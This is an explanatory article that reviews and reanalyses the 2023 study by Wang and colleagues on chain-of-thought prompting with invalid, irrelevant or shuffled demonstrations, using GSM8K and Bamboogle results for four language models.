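# Chain-of-thought prompting with invalid demonstrations: the 2023 study by Wang and colleagues

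## What did the study ask, and how was it set up?

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting is a way to get better answers from a large language model. The user places a few solved examples, with their reasoning written out, before a question, and the model then writes its own reasoning before it answers. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2023) rewrote the reasoning in such examples so that it no longer led to the answer. Models still reached 80–90% of their usual performance and produced coherent reasoning.

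The seven authors worked at Ohio State University, the University of Washington and Google Research. They first circulated the paper, *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, in December 2022, presented a version at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023, and published it that July at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. They softened the wording of their claim slightly between the workshop and ACL versions. In the workshop abstract, they wrote that invalid demonstrations matter "little" and that other features are "the actual key". In the ACL abstract, they wrote that chain-of-thought reasoning is "possible even with invalid demonstrations" and that the other features are "much more important".

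### Demonstrations, right and wrong

A language model continues the text it is given, which is called the prompt. A user can set a task by putting a few solved examples, or demonstrations, before the question. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's parameters. In standard prompting, a demonstration consists of a question and its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a series of written reasoning steps, called the rationale, between the two. In one of their demonstrations, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the question is how many he has now. The standard version gives only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought (CoT) version first works out that two cans hold six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11.

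With eight hand-written demonstrations, chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting raised accuracy on a set of school word problems from 15.6% to 46.9% for OpenAI's text-davinci-002, and from 17.9% to 56.9% for the largest version of Google's PaLM. Small models mostly did worse with CoT than without it.

Wei and colleagues also tested where the gain came from. They prompted LaMDA, another Google model, to write only an equation before its answer, to write only a row of dots (which allows extra computation but carries no content), or to give its reasoning after the answer. These variants scored 5.4%, 6.4% and 6.1% on the same word problems, compared with 6.5% for standard prompting and 14.3% for full CoT. So the benefit seems to require meaningful steps, written in words before the answer. Rationales by other writers and in other styles worked too. But all of these rationales were supposed to be correct,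 so the experiments didn't show whether correctness contributed to the benefit.

There was some reason to suspect that demonstrations might not need to be valid. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) had run a comparable test on simpler tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text. They gave models 16 demonstrations and replaced the correct labels with labels chosen at random from the available options. They tested six language models, each run in two ways, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Performance generally fell by no more than five percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Replacing the input texts with unrelated sentences often reduced performance more, as did removing the pairing of inputs with labels. Min and colleagues suggested that models learn the link between,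 say, a favourable review and the word "positive" during pretraining, their initial training on large amounts of text. The demonstrations then mainly show what sort of input to expect, which labels are available and what format to follow.

That result has limits. One model lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial phrases. Min and colleagues acknowledged later work by Junyeob Kim and others, who found that reversing the labels, rather than randomising them, lowers classification performance substantially. Min and colleagues tested only tasks where the model picks from a fixed set of options. They suspected that the finding would extend to tasks where the model writes its own text, but left this to future work.

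Wang's study, which shares two authors with theirs (Sewon Min and Luke Zettlemoyer), examines that case, where it is much less obvious that errors should be harmless. A label is only a word or short phrase, whereas a rationale is a chain of steps, and the model has to write a new one for each question and draw its answer from it. If the steps in the demonstrations don't follow from one another, the natural continuation is more steps like them and a wrong answer. Standard prompting gives the model no bad steps to copy. Wang and colleagues write that teaching a model to reason the wrong way "could be even worse than not doing so at all". On this view, invalid demonstrations should wipe out the benefit of CoT or push performance below that of standard prompting.

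If instead the model can already reason about such problems, and the demonstrations merely prompt it to do so step by step, most of the benefit should remain. The two views are not strictly exclusive, since a model might take some things from the demonstrations and supply others itself, but they differ enough for an experiment to tell them apart.

### The parts of a rationale

To corrupt rationales in a controlled way, Wang and colleagues divide them into two components. Bridging objects are the intermediate items a solution needs to reach the answer: numbers and equations in arithmetic, named entities in factual questions. Language templates are the surrounding words, which state relations and guide the model to the next object.

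In their running arithmetic example, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, they eat 35, and the question is how many are left. The valid rationale restates the two starting quantities, adds them (32 + 42 = 74), subtracts the chocolates eaten (74 - 35 = 39) and concludes that the answer is 39. In the factual example, the question is who the grandchild of Dambar Shah is. The valid rationale is that Dambar Shah was the father of Krishna Shah and Rudra Shah was the child of Krishna Shah, so the grandchild is Rudra Shah.

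| | Leah's chocolates | Dambar Shah's grandchild |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging objects | 32; 42; 32 + 42 = 74; 35; 74 - 35 = 39 | Dambar Shah; Krishna Shah; Rudra Shah |
| Language templates | "Originally, Leah had …"; "So in total they had …"; "After eating …" | "… was the father of …"; "… was the child of …" |

The division between the numbers or names and the sentences around them is somewhat artificial, because an equation such as 32 + 42 = 74 already contains the decision to add, which the words "in total" also express. But it lets an experimenter corrupt either part while leaving the other unchanged.

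### Tasks and demonstrations

The arithmetic problems come from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Human writers composed the problems and aimed for varied wording. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and a bright middle school pupil should be able to solve all of them. The collection includes worked solutions in ordinary language with the calculations marked, which proved useful for scoring. To save money, Wang and colleagues used a random sample of 800 of the 1,319 test problems.

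For factual questions, they used all 125 items of Bamboogle, a dataset Ofir Press and colleagues built in 2022. Its questions are "multi-hop", meaning a model has to combine several facts to answer them, as in the question about Dambar Shah's grandchild. Each question counts for 0.8 of a percentage point, so modest differences on Bamboogle deserve little weight.

Wang and colleagues chose both tasks because earlier work had found that CoT helps a great deal on them, and one cannot measure how much of a benefit survives where there was none to begin with. When Wei and colleagues tried text-davinci-002 on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, CoT lowered its accuracy from 79.5% to 73.5%, so the effect of corrupting the rationales there would have been hard to interpret. However, two tasks that both favour CoT cannot represent reasoning in general. Some other tasks with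 large gains were left out because their rationales did not suit the planned alterations. In joining up the last letters of several words, for instance, nearly every step has the same form, which leaves no distinct templates to alter and no real order to disturb.

The GSM8K prompt contained eight demonstrations and the Bamboogle prompt four. The GSM8K demonstrations were easy arithmetic problems about things like trees in a grove, cars in a parking lot, Leah's chocolates and a purchase of bagels, and each needed one or two calculations. Many of the test problems needed more, so even with valid demonstrations the model had to produce longer solutions than any in the prompt. The Bamboogle demonstrations were factual questions about which of two men lived longer, why the founder of a fashion label died, who Dambar Shah's grandchild was, and whether two film directors came from the same country.

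Wang and colleagues took these demonstrations from the earlier CoT papers and edited them lightly. They moved steps that merely restate the question to the front, expanded steps that were too terse, and cut steps that did not help reach the answer. This gave the rationales a more uniform structure and made it easier to alter one component at a time. With text-davinci-002, the edits changed accuracy on GSM8K from 48.1% to 48.5% and the answer score on Bamboogle from 43.1 to 45.2, so the edited prompts are fair substitutes for the originals.

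### Models

Wang and colleagues mainly used text-davinci-002, a model offered through OpenAI's public API that they describe as having 175 billion parameters. They repeated the tests on its successor, text-davinci-003, and on Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM. They left out the original GPT-3 because it gained little from CoT in preliminary trials.

These models differ in their training after pretraining. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 further on sample answers written by people and on model outputs that human raters had given top marks. For text-davinci-003 it used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, trained on people's preferences between outputs, scores the language model's answers, and the language model learns to raise its score. PaLM had no such additional training. Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, which Longpre and Roberts (2023), in *The Flan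 Collection*, describe as training on a wide variety of instructions. Its training also covered arithmetic and factual questions with rationales attached. Flan-PaLM had therefore been trained on the kinds of task used in the study, which makes it a useful comparison for judging how much a model depends on its demonstrations.

Wang and colleagues do not give PaLM's size, and readers cannot infer it from their scores. Their PaLM reached 37.0% on GSM8K with CoT, which falls between the scores Wei and colleagues had reported for the version with 62 billion parameters (29.9%) and the one with 540 billion (56.9%).

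All models generated text by greedy decoding, in which the model outputs the token (a word or piece of a word) with the highest probability at each step. This follows the original CoT experiments and avoids the randomness of sampling, but results can still depend considerably on the particular demonstrations. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, LaMDA's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 14.3% to 17.6% when a different co-author wrote the rationales. Wang's team used a single prompt for each setting on each task, so a gap of two or three points between settings may reflect chance differences in wording.

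The study used two OpenAI models that the company told developers to replace by 4 January 2024, so an exact rerun is now difficult. The prompts and recorded outputs are still available.

### Scoring the answer and the steps

Researchers usually score such experiments by the final answer. For GSM8K, the score is accuracy, the share of problems with a correct final number. For Bamboogle, where answers are names or short phrases, the score is F1, which gives credit for partial overlap with the reference answer. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of the model's answer that is correct, and recall R is the share of the correct answer that the model gave.

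Wang and colleagues thought final-answer accuracy was inadequate for studying reasoning. It gives no credit to a rationale that is right until a slip in the last step, but full credit to a muddled one that reaches the right number by chance. An earlier error analysis by Wei and colleagues gives some idea of how often each happens. They read 50 of LaMDA's correct GSM8K solutions and found sound reasoning in nearly all of them. Of 50 wrong solutions, 46% were almost correct apart from a minor mistake, such as a miscalculation or a missing step. So on GSM8K, the main problem with accuracy is that it gives no credit for nearly correct reasoning.

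Wang and colleagues also scored the steps, by checking which bridging objects appear in the model's rationale. They counted only the objects that the model has to derive, since it can copy numbers and names already in the question. If the problem about Leah's chocolates were a test problem, the relevant numbers would be 74 and 39. A model that found 74 but got the subtraction wrong would have a recall of one half and an accuracy of zero. For GSM8K, they took the derived numbers from the worked solutions and computed both recall and F1. They ignored whole equations, because a model may write "5 plus 3 is 8" instead of "5 + 3 = 8". For Bamboogle, they marked the intermediate entities by hand and computed only recall.

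Wang and colleagues call these intermediate scores "arguably a more faithful measurement" of a rationale's quality. That is probably right for near misses, but these scores have a flaw too, because they can penalize correct reasoning. For example, one can solve the chocolate problem by subtracting the 35 from the sister's 42, which leaves 7, and adding Leah's 32. The answer and every step are correct, but recall is again one half because 74 never appears.

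Conversely, a model might produce the right number in a wrong sentence, which would inflate the intermediate scores. Wang and colleagues checked for this by reading 20 randomly chosen outputs for each of the eight settings that produce rationales. Wherever the model had reached a correct bridging object, the words of that step were also correct. For any one setting, a clean sample of 20 is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, but the absence of exceptions in all eight makes it unlikely that such errors inflated the scores by much.

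## How much performance survives when the demonstrated reasoning is invalid?

Most of the performance survives, though less than "80–90%" suggests. With text-davinci-002, invalid demonstrations lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 48.5% to 39.5%, still far above the 15.4% of standard prompting. Some of the benefit of CoT remained for this model and the other three. How much remained depends on the baseline, and the study left out an important one.

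### Writing the invalid rationales

Wang and colleagues rewrote every rationale by hand. They kept the opening steps, which only restate facts from the question, and changed both the bridging objects and the language templates in all later steps. They wanted to leave hardly any valid reasoning that could help solve the problem, so small errors, such as a single wrong sum, would not have been enough.

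In the problem about Leah's chocolates, the invalid rationale starts with the same two quantities as the valid one but subtracts them instead of adding them. The result, that Leah's sister had 42 - 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah, is true but does not help solve the problem. The rationale then adds the chocolates eaten to that difference (10 + 35 = 45) and subtracts a 6 that appears nowhere in the question (45 - 6 = 39). The final answer, 39, happens to be correct.

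The invalid rationale about Dambar Shah's grandchild connects people through a kingdom instead of family ties. Dambar Shah was king of the Gorkha Kingdom, which was established by Prince Dravya Shah, who had a child named Rudra Shah, so the grandchild is Rudra Shah. In another demonstration, the question is whether two film directors come from the same country, and the rationale uses the genres of their films in place of their nationalities. Dystopian stories mostly take place in Britain and comedies mostly happen in Australia, so the answer is no.

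These rationales are invalid in the sense that their steps do not establish the answer. Every equation in the eight arithmetic ones is still calculated correctly, and only the choice of what to calculate is wrong. The steps also stay on the topic of the question and follow one another in order, two features that Wang and colleagues later disrupted in six further alterations. The team wrote only one set of invalid rationales for each task and did not use a classification of fallacies (they list a more systematic treatment as future work), so other kinds of bad reasoning might do more or less harm.

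### Two readings of "80–90%"

The table gives the final-answer scores (accuracy for GSM8K, F1 for Bamboogle). The last two columns are calculated from the paper's scores and do not appear in the paper.

| Model | Task | Standard | CoT | Invalid | Retention | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 81% | 73% |
| text-davinci-002 | Bamboogle | 20.6 | 45.2 | 39.4 | 87% | 76% |
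| text-davinci-003 | GSM8K | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 94% | 92% |
| text-davinci-003 | Bamboogle | 25.1 | 59.5 | 56.4 | 95% | 91% |
| PaLM | GSM8K | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 86% | 76% |
| PaLM | Bamboogle | 31.0 | 54.8 | 46.1 | 84% | 63% |
| Flan-PaLM | GSM8K | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 101% | 101% |
| Flan-PaLM | Bamboogle | 36.5 | 56.9 | 52.8 | 93% | 80% |

Retention is the invalid score divided by the CoT score. For text-davinci-002 on GSM8K, that is 39.5 / 48.5, or 81%. This is the sense in which Wang and colleagues write of 80–90%. Retained gain leaves out what the model could already do with standard prompting:

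retained gain = (invalid - standard) / (CoT - standard) = (39.5 - 15.4) / (48.5 - 15.4) = 24.1 / 33.1 ≈ 73%

The two measures differ because retention also counts problems the model can solve without demonstrated reasoning. If the invalid rationales had been no better than standard prompting, text-davinci-002's retention would still have been 32% on GSM8K and 46% on Bamboogle, and PaLM's would have been 57% on Bamboogle, but retained gain would have been zero in all three cases. Retained gain is therefore the better measure of how much of CoT's benefit depends on valid demonstrations. That share is about a quarter for text-davinci-002 and more than a third for PaLM on Bamboogle.

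Flan-PaLM scored 0.6 points higher on GSM8K with invalid demonstrations than with valid ones, but this is only about five problems out of 800, too small a difference to be meaningful. Flan-PaLM and text-davinci-003 lost the least on GSM8K, which suggests that what a model already knows about the task affects how well it performs with invalid demonstrations.

Scores for intermediate steps fell less than scores for final answers. With text-davinci-002, recall of bridging objects fell from 43.9 to 39.8 on GSM8K (91% retained) and from 45.2 to 44.4 on Bamboogle (98% retained). All four models retained more than 90% on these measures. With text-davinci-003 on GSM8K, recall rose from 48.4 to 50.2, while accuracy fell by three points. The retained gain cannot be calculated for these scores because standard prompting produces no rationale to score.

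Part of this contrast comes from the scoring, because recall gives credit for nearly correct solutions and accuracy does not. On Bamboogle, text-davinci-002 found nearly as many of the intermediate entities as it did with valid demonstrations, so most of the loss in accuracy must have come from the final step or the form of the answer. The intermediate scores suggest that the model still reasons in the right general way, but they understate the drop in correct answers.

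### What the models wrote

Wang and colleagues also read the generated rationales and found that those produced after invalid demonstrations looked much like those produced after valid ones. When the final answer was correct, the model had almost always reached it through valid steps. It did not copy the demonstrations' subtraction of unexplained numbers.

That finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because it concerns only correct answers. Wei and colleagues, who had found the same when they checked LaMDA's correct solutions, explained that a model is unlikely to reach the right number by coincidence when the answer can be any number. They found that a model was much more likely to reach the right answer through wrong reasoning when a task had only two or a few options. On GSM8K, correct answers will therefore almost always come with sound reasoning, whatever the prompt. It is more telling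 that text-davinci-002 still solved 39.5% of the problems after eight demonstrations with invalid reasoning.

To see whether the errors differed, Wang and colleagues took 20 GSM8K problems that text-davinci-002 solved only with the valid demonstrations and 20 that it solved only with the invalid ones. They sorted the wrong solutions into three types:

| Type of error | Errors after invalid demonstrations | Errors after valid demonstrations |
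|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 4 | 4 |
| One step missing | 7 | 5 |
| Misunderstanding of the problem | 9 | 11 |

The distributions of error types are similar, but samples this small could miss large differences. With 20 solutions in each sample, the share of an error type would have to differ by roughly 30 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual level.

The team also grouped the GSM8K problems by the number of steps they require and found a drop of about the same size at each level of difficulty. Small extra errors at every step could produce a similar pattern, so this result doesn't rule out that bad demonstrations disturb long chains of reasoning more than short ones. If the chance of getting each step right fell from 80% to 75%, accuracy would drop by about 8 points on two-step problems, 9 on four-step problems and 7 on eight-step problems. Errors accumulate over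 more steps, but accuracy on the longest problems is lower to begin with and has less room to fall.

### Is the drop due to chance?

Wang and colleagues concluded from these results that there is a "low chance for any systematic difference" between the two settings. Their own counts contradict this, at least for correct answers on GSM8K.

On 196 of the 800 problems, text-davinci-002 answered correctly in only one of the two settings. The invalid demonstrations led to the correct answer on 62 of these, and the valid demonstrations on 134, more than twice as many. Wang and colleagues present the 62 as further evidence that validity has no strong connection with the quality of the output. But almost any change to a prompt will correct some answers and spoil others, so the uneven split matters more than the fact that the invalid demonstrations did better on some problems.

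A McNemar test, which the paper does not include, is designed for such paired results. It ignores the problems on which both settings succeeded or both failed, and asks whether the rest split about evenly, as they should if the demonstrations made no difference. The statistic is

χ² = (134 - 62)² / (134 + 62) = 5184 / 196 ≈ 26

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 one time in twenty, but it produces a value as high as 26 less than once in a million times. The drop on GSM8K is therefore real, though its size is less certain. A 95% interval around the nine-point difference runs from about 5.6 to 12.4 points. That interval accounts for random variation in which problems were sampled, but not in which demonstrations the team wrote.

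On 20 of the 125 Bamboogle questions, only one of the two settings gave the correct answer: CoT on 14 and invalid reasoning on 6. A fair coin flipped 20 times would give a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time, so the result doesn't establish a drop in performance, but it also gives little reason to think there was none.

The paper doesn't report paired counts for the other models, but its scores set some bounds. The three-point loss of text-davinci-003 on GSM8K is 24 problems, which could well be due to chance if results under the two settings differed on 150 problems or more. PaLM's loss of 5.2 points could be due to chance only if results under the two settings differed on about 450 of the 800 problems, which is hard to believe.

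The error table compares equal samples of 20 from unequal pools: 134 problems solved only after valid demonstrations and 62 solved only after invalid ones. If the samples were representative, about 47 of the failures after invalid demonstrations had a missing step, compared with about 16 of the failures after valid ones, and the other two types of error were also more frequent after invalid demonstrations. Wang and colleagues can fairly claim that text-davinci-002 made the same kinds of mistakes in both settings, but it made more of them after invalid demonstrations.

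### Right answers after wrong reasoning

Seven of the eight invalid arithmetic demonstrations end in the right answer, including Leah's 39. The exception, a problem about golf balls, ends in 37 instead of 33. Some of the odd steps in the other seven, such as the unexplained 6, are there because they bring the calculation back to the correct number. In the factual prompt, two of the four answers are right. Of the other two, one names the wrong man as having lived longer, and the other gives intoxication instead of a shooting as the cause of a fashion designer's death.

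So the arithmetic experiment mostly tests bad steps between a question and its correct answer. This would matter if models relied more on the stated answer than on the steps before it, and there is recent evidence that some do. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models a GSM8K question with a finished chain of reasoning and asked for the answer. The reasoning and the closing line ("The answer is …") were varied separately. Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, scored 100% when both were correct, 95% when only the reasoning was corrupted, 40% when only the closing line was wrong, and 2% when both were wrong. Qwen3-8B gave nearly the same results.

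A researcher who corrupted only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that reasoning hardly matters, because the model was copying the answer from the last line. But this test is only loosely comparable to the invalid demonstrations. Garcia's chains belonged to the question being asked, so the model could copy the answer. The chains in the 2023 study belonged to other questions, so copying an answer such as 39 would not help. The effect also varied by model. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer every time, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) did so 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B, the largest model Garcia tested, did so 1% of the time.

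There is also reason to doubt that the right answers account for most of the performance, because the standard prompt contains right answers for all eight problems too, and text-davinci-002 scored only 15.4% with it. The invalid steps must have helped, if only by showing the model that it should write steps. The design doesn't show whether they would have helped as much if they had led to wrong answers.

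One experiment suggests that whether a demonstration's answer matches its steps may matter more than whether the answer is right. In *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhuosheng Zhang and colleagues took hand-written demonstrations and shuffled either the questions, the rationales or the answers among them. Accuracy fell from 91.7% to 73.8% with shuffled questions, to 43.8% with shuffled rationales, and to 17.0% with shuffled answers. (The model was apparently text-davinci-002 and the task MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems on which the unaltered prompt also scored 91.7%.) With shuffled answers, a demonstration's steps might lead to 39 while its stated answer was 8. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such examples teach a model to predict answers "without basis".

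In all eight invalid arithmetic rationales from the 2023 study, including the one about golf balls, the result of the last equation matches the stated answer. The model could therefore still learn from them to finish its calculation and report the result. Zhang and colleagues also found that their own method, which has a model write the demonstrations for a varied set of questions, lost little performance on MultiArith even when half of the demonstrations had wrong answers. This finding is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it.

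It is less clear how much a mismatch lowers performance. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) describes a milder result from a similar shuffling test with three demonstrations. Performance fell but stayed above the level reached without demonstrations, and irrelevant or inaccurate steps lowered it more than shuffling did.

### The missing baseline

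Besides standard prompting, another alternative to valid demonstrations is to give none and simply ask for reasoning. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write its reasoning, and then used a second prompt to extract the final answer. This raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002 on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. Wang and colleagues did not include this condition, although Kojima's paper had appeared seven months before theirs.

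Both teams used text-davinci-002 with greedy decoding, so their scores can be set side by side:

| Prompt for text-davinci-002 | Kojima and colleagues, full GSM8K test set | Wang and colleagues, sample of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight standard demonstrations | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Eight CoT demonstrations | 48.7 | 48.5 |
| Eight invalid demonstrations | not tested | 39.5 |
| "Let's think step by step", no demonstrations | 40.7 | not tested |

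The two teams used different test samples, and Wang's team had lightly edited the CoT demonstrations, but their results agree to within 0.2 points on the two conditions that both ran, so the comparison between the remaining two conditions is fairly trustworthy. Eight invalid demonstrations did about as well as a one-sentence prompt with no demonstrations. The 1.2-point difference is well within the sampling error for 800 problems.

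Invalid demonstrations kept 73% of the gain that CoT prompting makes over standard prompting, but much of that gain comes from getting the model to write out its steps, which a short instruction also achieves. Valid demonstrations added about eight points beyond the instruction, and the invalid ones seem to have added nothing. On this comparison, validity accounts for roughly everything that worked examples contribute over a plain request to reason.

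That conclusion is tentative because neither study ran all the conditions on the same problems. The invalid demonstrations may have helped in some ways, such as by showing the format, and misled the model in others, so that the effects cancelled out. No such comparison is possible for Bamboogle, because Kojima and colleagues did their work before that dataset existed. Their PaLM result doesn't help either, since the version with 540 billion parameters scored 43.0% on GSM8K without demonstrations, higher than the PaLM of unstated size in the 2023 study scored with valid ones.

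Demonstrations had even less to add for text-davinci-003. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), by a separate group despite the shared surname, reported 56.4% on GSM8K with "Let's think step by step" and 58.4% with eight CoT demonstrations. The second score is almost four points higher than the 54.5% from the edited demonstrations in the study of invalid reasoning, so exact comparisons between the two papers are risky. Within *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, however, valid demonstrations scored only two points higher than the instruction. A model that gains so little from good examples can hardly lose much from bad ones, so the 92% of the gain that text-davinci-003 retained is weak evidence of how it learns from demonstrations. The problem is greater with newer models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that for strong models,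 such as the larger ones in the Qwen2.5 series, CoT demonstrations generally did not improve mathematical reasoning over an instruction alone.

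## If validity matters little, which features of a demonstration matter?

The invalid rationales stayed on the topic of the question, and their steps still built on one another. Wang and colleagues called these two properties relevance and coherence, and suspected that they explained why so much of the performance remained.

A part of a rationale is relevant if it draws on the corresponding part of the question. Bridging objects must start from the exact numbers or names in the question. Language templates must concern the same people, things and relations, and lead towards what the question asks. A sentence about Patricia's hair is irrelevant to a question about Leah's chocolates. A part is coherent if none of its steps depends on a later one. The bridging objects are incoherent if, for example, 32 + 42 = 74 comes before either 32 or 42 has appeared.

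### Six alterations

Wang and colleagues made six alterations. Each started from the valid rationales and removed one of two features from the bridging objects, the language templates, or both.

To remove relevance, Wang and colleagues replaced objects from the question, such as numbers or names, with random ones and changed the later steps to fit. They replaced the templates with the wording of a randomly chosen solution from GSM8K's training set or, for Bamboogle, with unrelated wording written by hand. To remove coherence, they shuffled the order of the objects or the templates.

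| Alteration | What becomes of Leah's rationale |
|---|---|
| Incoherent objects | Leah starts with 32 + 42 = 74 chocolates and her sister with 32. Together they have 74 - 35 = 39. They eat 35 and have 42 left. Answer: 39 |
| Irrelevant objects | Leah starts with 19 and her sister with 31, which makes 19 + 31 = 50. They eat 29 and have 50 - 29 = 21 left. Answer: 21 |
| Incoherent templates | They eat 32 and have 42 left. Leah starts with 32 + 42 = 74 and her sister with 35. Together they have 74 - 35 = 39. Answer: 39 |
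| Irrelevant templates | Patricia wants to donate 32 inches of hair and keep 42, so she needs 32 + 42 = 74. She has 35, so she must grow 74 - 35 = 39 more. Answer: 39 |

The "no coherence" version combines the two shuffles, so the sisters eat 32 + 42 = 74 chocolates before the text gives the number they started with. The "no relevance" version correctly solves a different problem, about Patricia's hair, with the numbers 19, 31 and 29.

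### Results on arithmetic

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, with three earlier conditions for comparison.

| Demonstrations | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid CoT | 48.5 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 | 51.5 | 31.8 | 64.4 |
| Incoherent objects | 35.8 | 50.4 | 33.5 | 65.8 |
| Irrelevant objects | 27.5 | 47.2 | 21.2 | 64.6 |
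| Incoherent templates | 25.8 | 41.9 | 21.9 | 63.9 |
| Irrelevant templates | 32.8 | 51.8 | 20.4 | 64.9 |
| No coherence | 23.1 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 64.2 |
| No relevance | 11.0 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 64.5 |
| Standard prompting | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 21.8 |

With text-davinci-002, all six alterations lowered accuracy more than invalid reasoning did. Their scores are all below the 40.7% that Kojima's team got from the same model with "Let's think step by step" and no demonstrations, so these demonstrations seem to have hurt performance. Removing relevance entirely brought accuracy below that of standard prompting.

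Wang and colleagues concluded that relevance matters more than coherence for bridging objects, and that coherence matters a lot for templates. With text-davinci-003, recall of intermediate numbers was 14 points lower with irrelevant objects than with incoherent ones (32.5 against 46.5), but accuracy was only about three points lower.

The effects of the two kinds of relevance also combined differently in the two models. For text-davinci-002, irrelevant objects lowered the score by 21 points, irrelevant templates by about 16, and both together by 37.5, roughly the sum. For text-davinci-003, the separate drops were only 7 and 3 points, but the combined drop was 38. Either the right numbers or the right subject seems to have been enough for the newer model to keep addressing the question.

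Flan-PaLM, which had trained on such tasks, scored between 63.9% and 65.8% with each of the six alterations, no worse than with valid demonstrations. The prompt still had to show some steps, since the model scored 21.8% with standard prompting.

### Results on factual questions

On Bamboogle the pattern is less clear:

| Demonstrations | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
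| Valid CoT | 45.2 | 59.5 | 54.8 | 56.9 |
| Incoherent objects | 37.4 | 55.2 | 25.7 | 49.3 |
| Irrelevant objects | 34.0 | 56.9 | 47.7 | 52.8 |
| Incoherent templates | 32.1 | 51.4 | 35.5 | 52.0 |
| Irrelevant templates | 29.4 | 59.3 | 30.6 | 53.5 |
| No coherence | 33.8 | 55.2 | 33.6 | 54.0 |
| No relevance | 23.9 | 49.0 | 14.3 | 51.9 |
| Standard prompting | 20.6 | 25.1 | 31.0 | 36.5 |

With 125 questions, sampling error alone can move a score by about eight points in either direction. For text-davinci-002, five of the six alterations fall between 29.4 and 37.4, so their ranking means little. Removing all relevance lowered scores most for the two OpenAI models and PaLM, but text-davinci-003 still scored 49.0, almost twice its score with standard prompting.

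With PaLM, the order of bridging objects mattered more than their relevance, the reverse of the result with the OpenAI model. Shuffling the names and facts lowered PaLM's score by 29 points, to below its score with standard prompting, while using unrelated names lowered it by only 7. Wang and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, training data or model size could explain the difference between the models.

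The shuffle itself may be another reason, because it does more damage to factual rationales than to arithmetic ones. A sentence about chocolates still reads normally when one number replaces another. In the factual prompt, names, ages and countries changed places, so that "65" became a person who died at the age of 69 and a film director became his own director. Substituting unrelated names still left ordinary sentences. The shuffle can't be the whole explanation, however, since text-davinci-002 lost only eight points with the same garbled prompt.

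### What the models copied

Wang and colleagues read 20 of text-davinci-002's GSM8K outputs from the "no relevance" condition and found that 15 used numbers and wording unrelated to the question. Many were about stock subjects such as cats and dogs or passengers and buses, which the team thought might be common in the mathematical part of the pretraining data. With incoherent templates, 14 of 20 outputs had their wording in the wrong order. When the demonstrations had irrelevant numbers, the model's rationales used fewer than 60% of the numbers in the question, compared with about 80% in the other conditions.

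So the model did imitate its demonstrations in some respects, but not in their invalid reasoning. One possible reason is that the invalid rationales contain different errors. One divides by a number of workers that isn't in the question, and another subtracts 1, so there is no common error to pick up. But all eight irrelevant rationales are unrelated to their questions, which makes a fairly clear pattern.

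### How much the design can support

The altered rationales are also invalid, since statements about Patricia's hair cannot support a conclusion about Leah's chocolates. The experiment therefore compares several kinds of invalid reasoning, the mildest of which stays on topic and in order. It does not compare the importance of validity with that of relevance and coherence as independent factors.

The problem is most serious for coherence. Shuffling breaks a rationale's logic as well as its order, so order can explain at most the loss beyond what invalid reasoning causes. For bridging objects on GSM8K, this extra loss was 3.7 points with text-davinci-002 and 1.1 with text-davinci-003, and PaLM did slightly better with shuffled objects than with invalid reasoning. These results give little evidence that the order of the numbers matters. For templates, the extra loss was 10 to 14 points in all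 three models, which is stronger evidence that their order matters.

Even there, the shuffles not only changed the order but also separated numbers from the words they belonged to. This made the rationales misstate the question, for example by giving Leah 74 chocolates. A cleaner test of order would move whole sentences intact, but none of the six alterations did this.

Replacing the numbers creates a different problem because it also changes the final answer. All eight arithmetic demonstrations with irrelevant objects end in a wrong answer, whereas seven of the eight invalid demonstrations end in the right answer. The 21-point loss from irrelevant objects may therefore be partly due to the wrong answers.

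The shuffled prompts offer some evidence about another suspected cause of harm, a mismatch between a demonstration's steps and its stated answer. The last step never gives the stated answer in the demonstrations with incoherent objects (in one, the sisters have 42 left, but the stated answer is 39), while it always does in those with incoherent templates. Yet text-davinci-002 scored ten points higher with the incoherent objects. A mismatch in the last step is evidently not very harmful by itself, at least when the stated answer appears earlier in the rationale.

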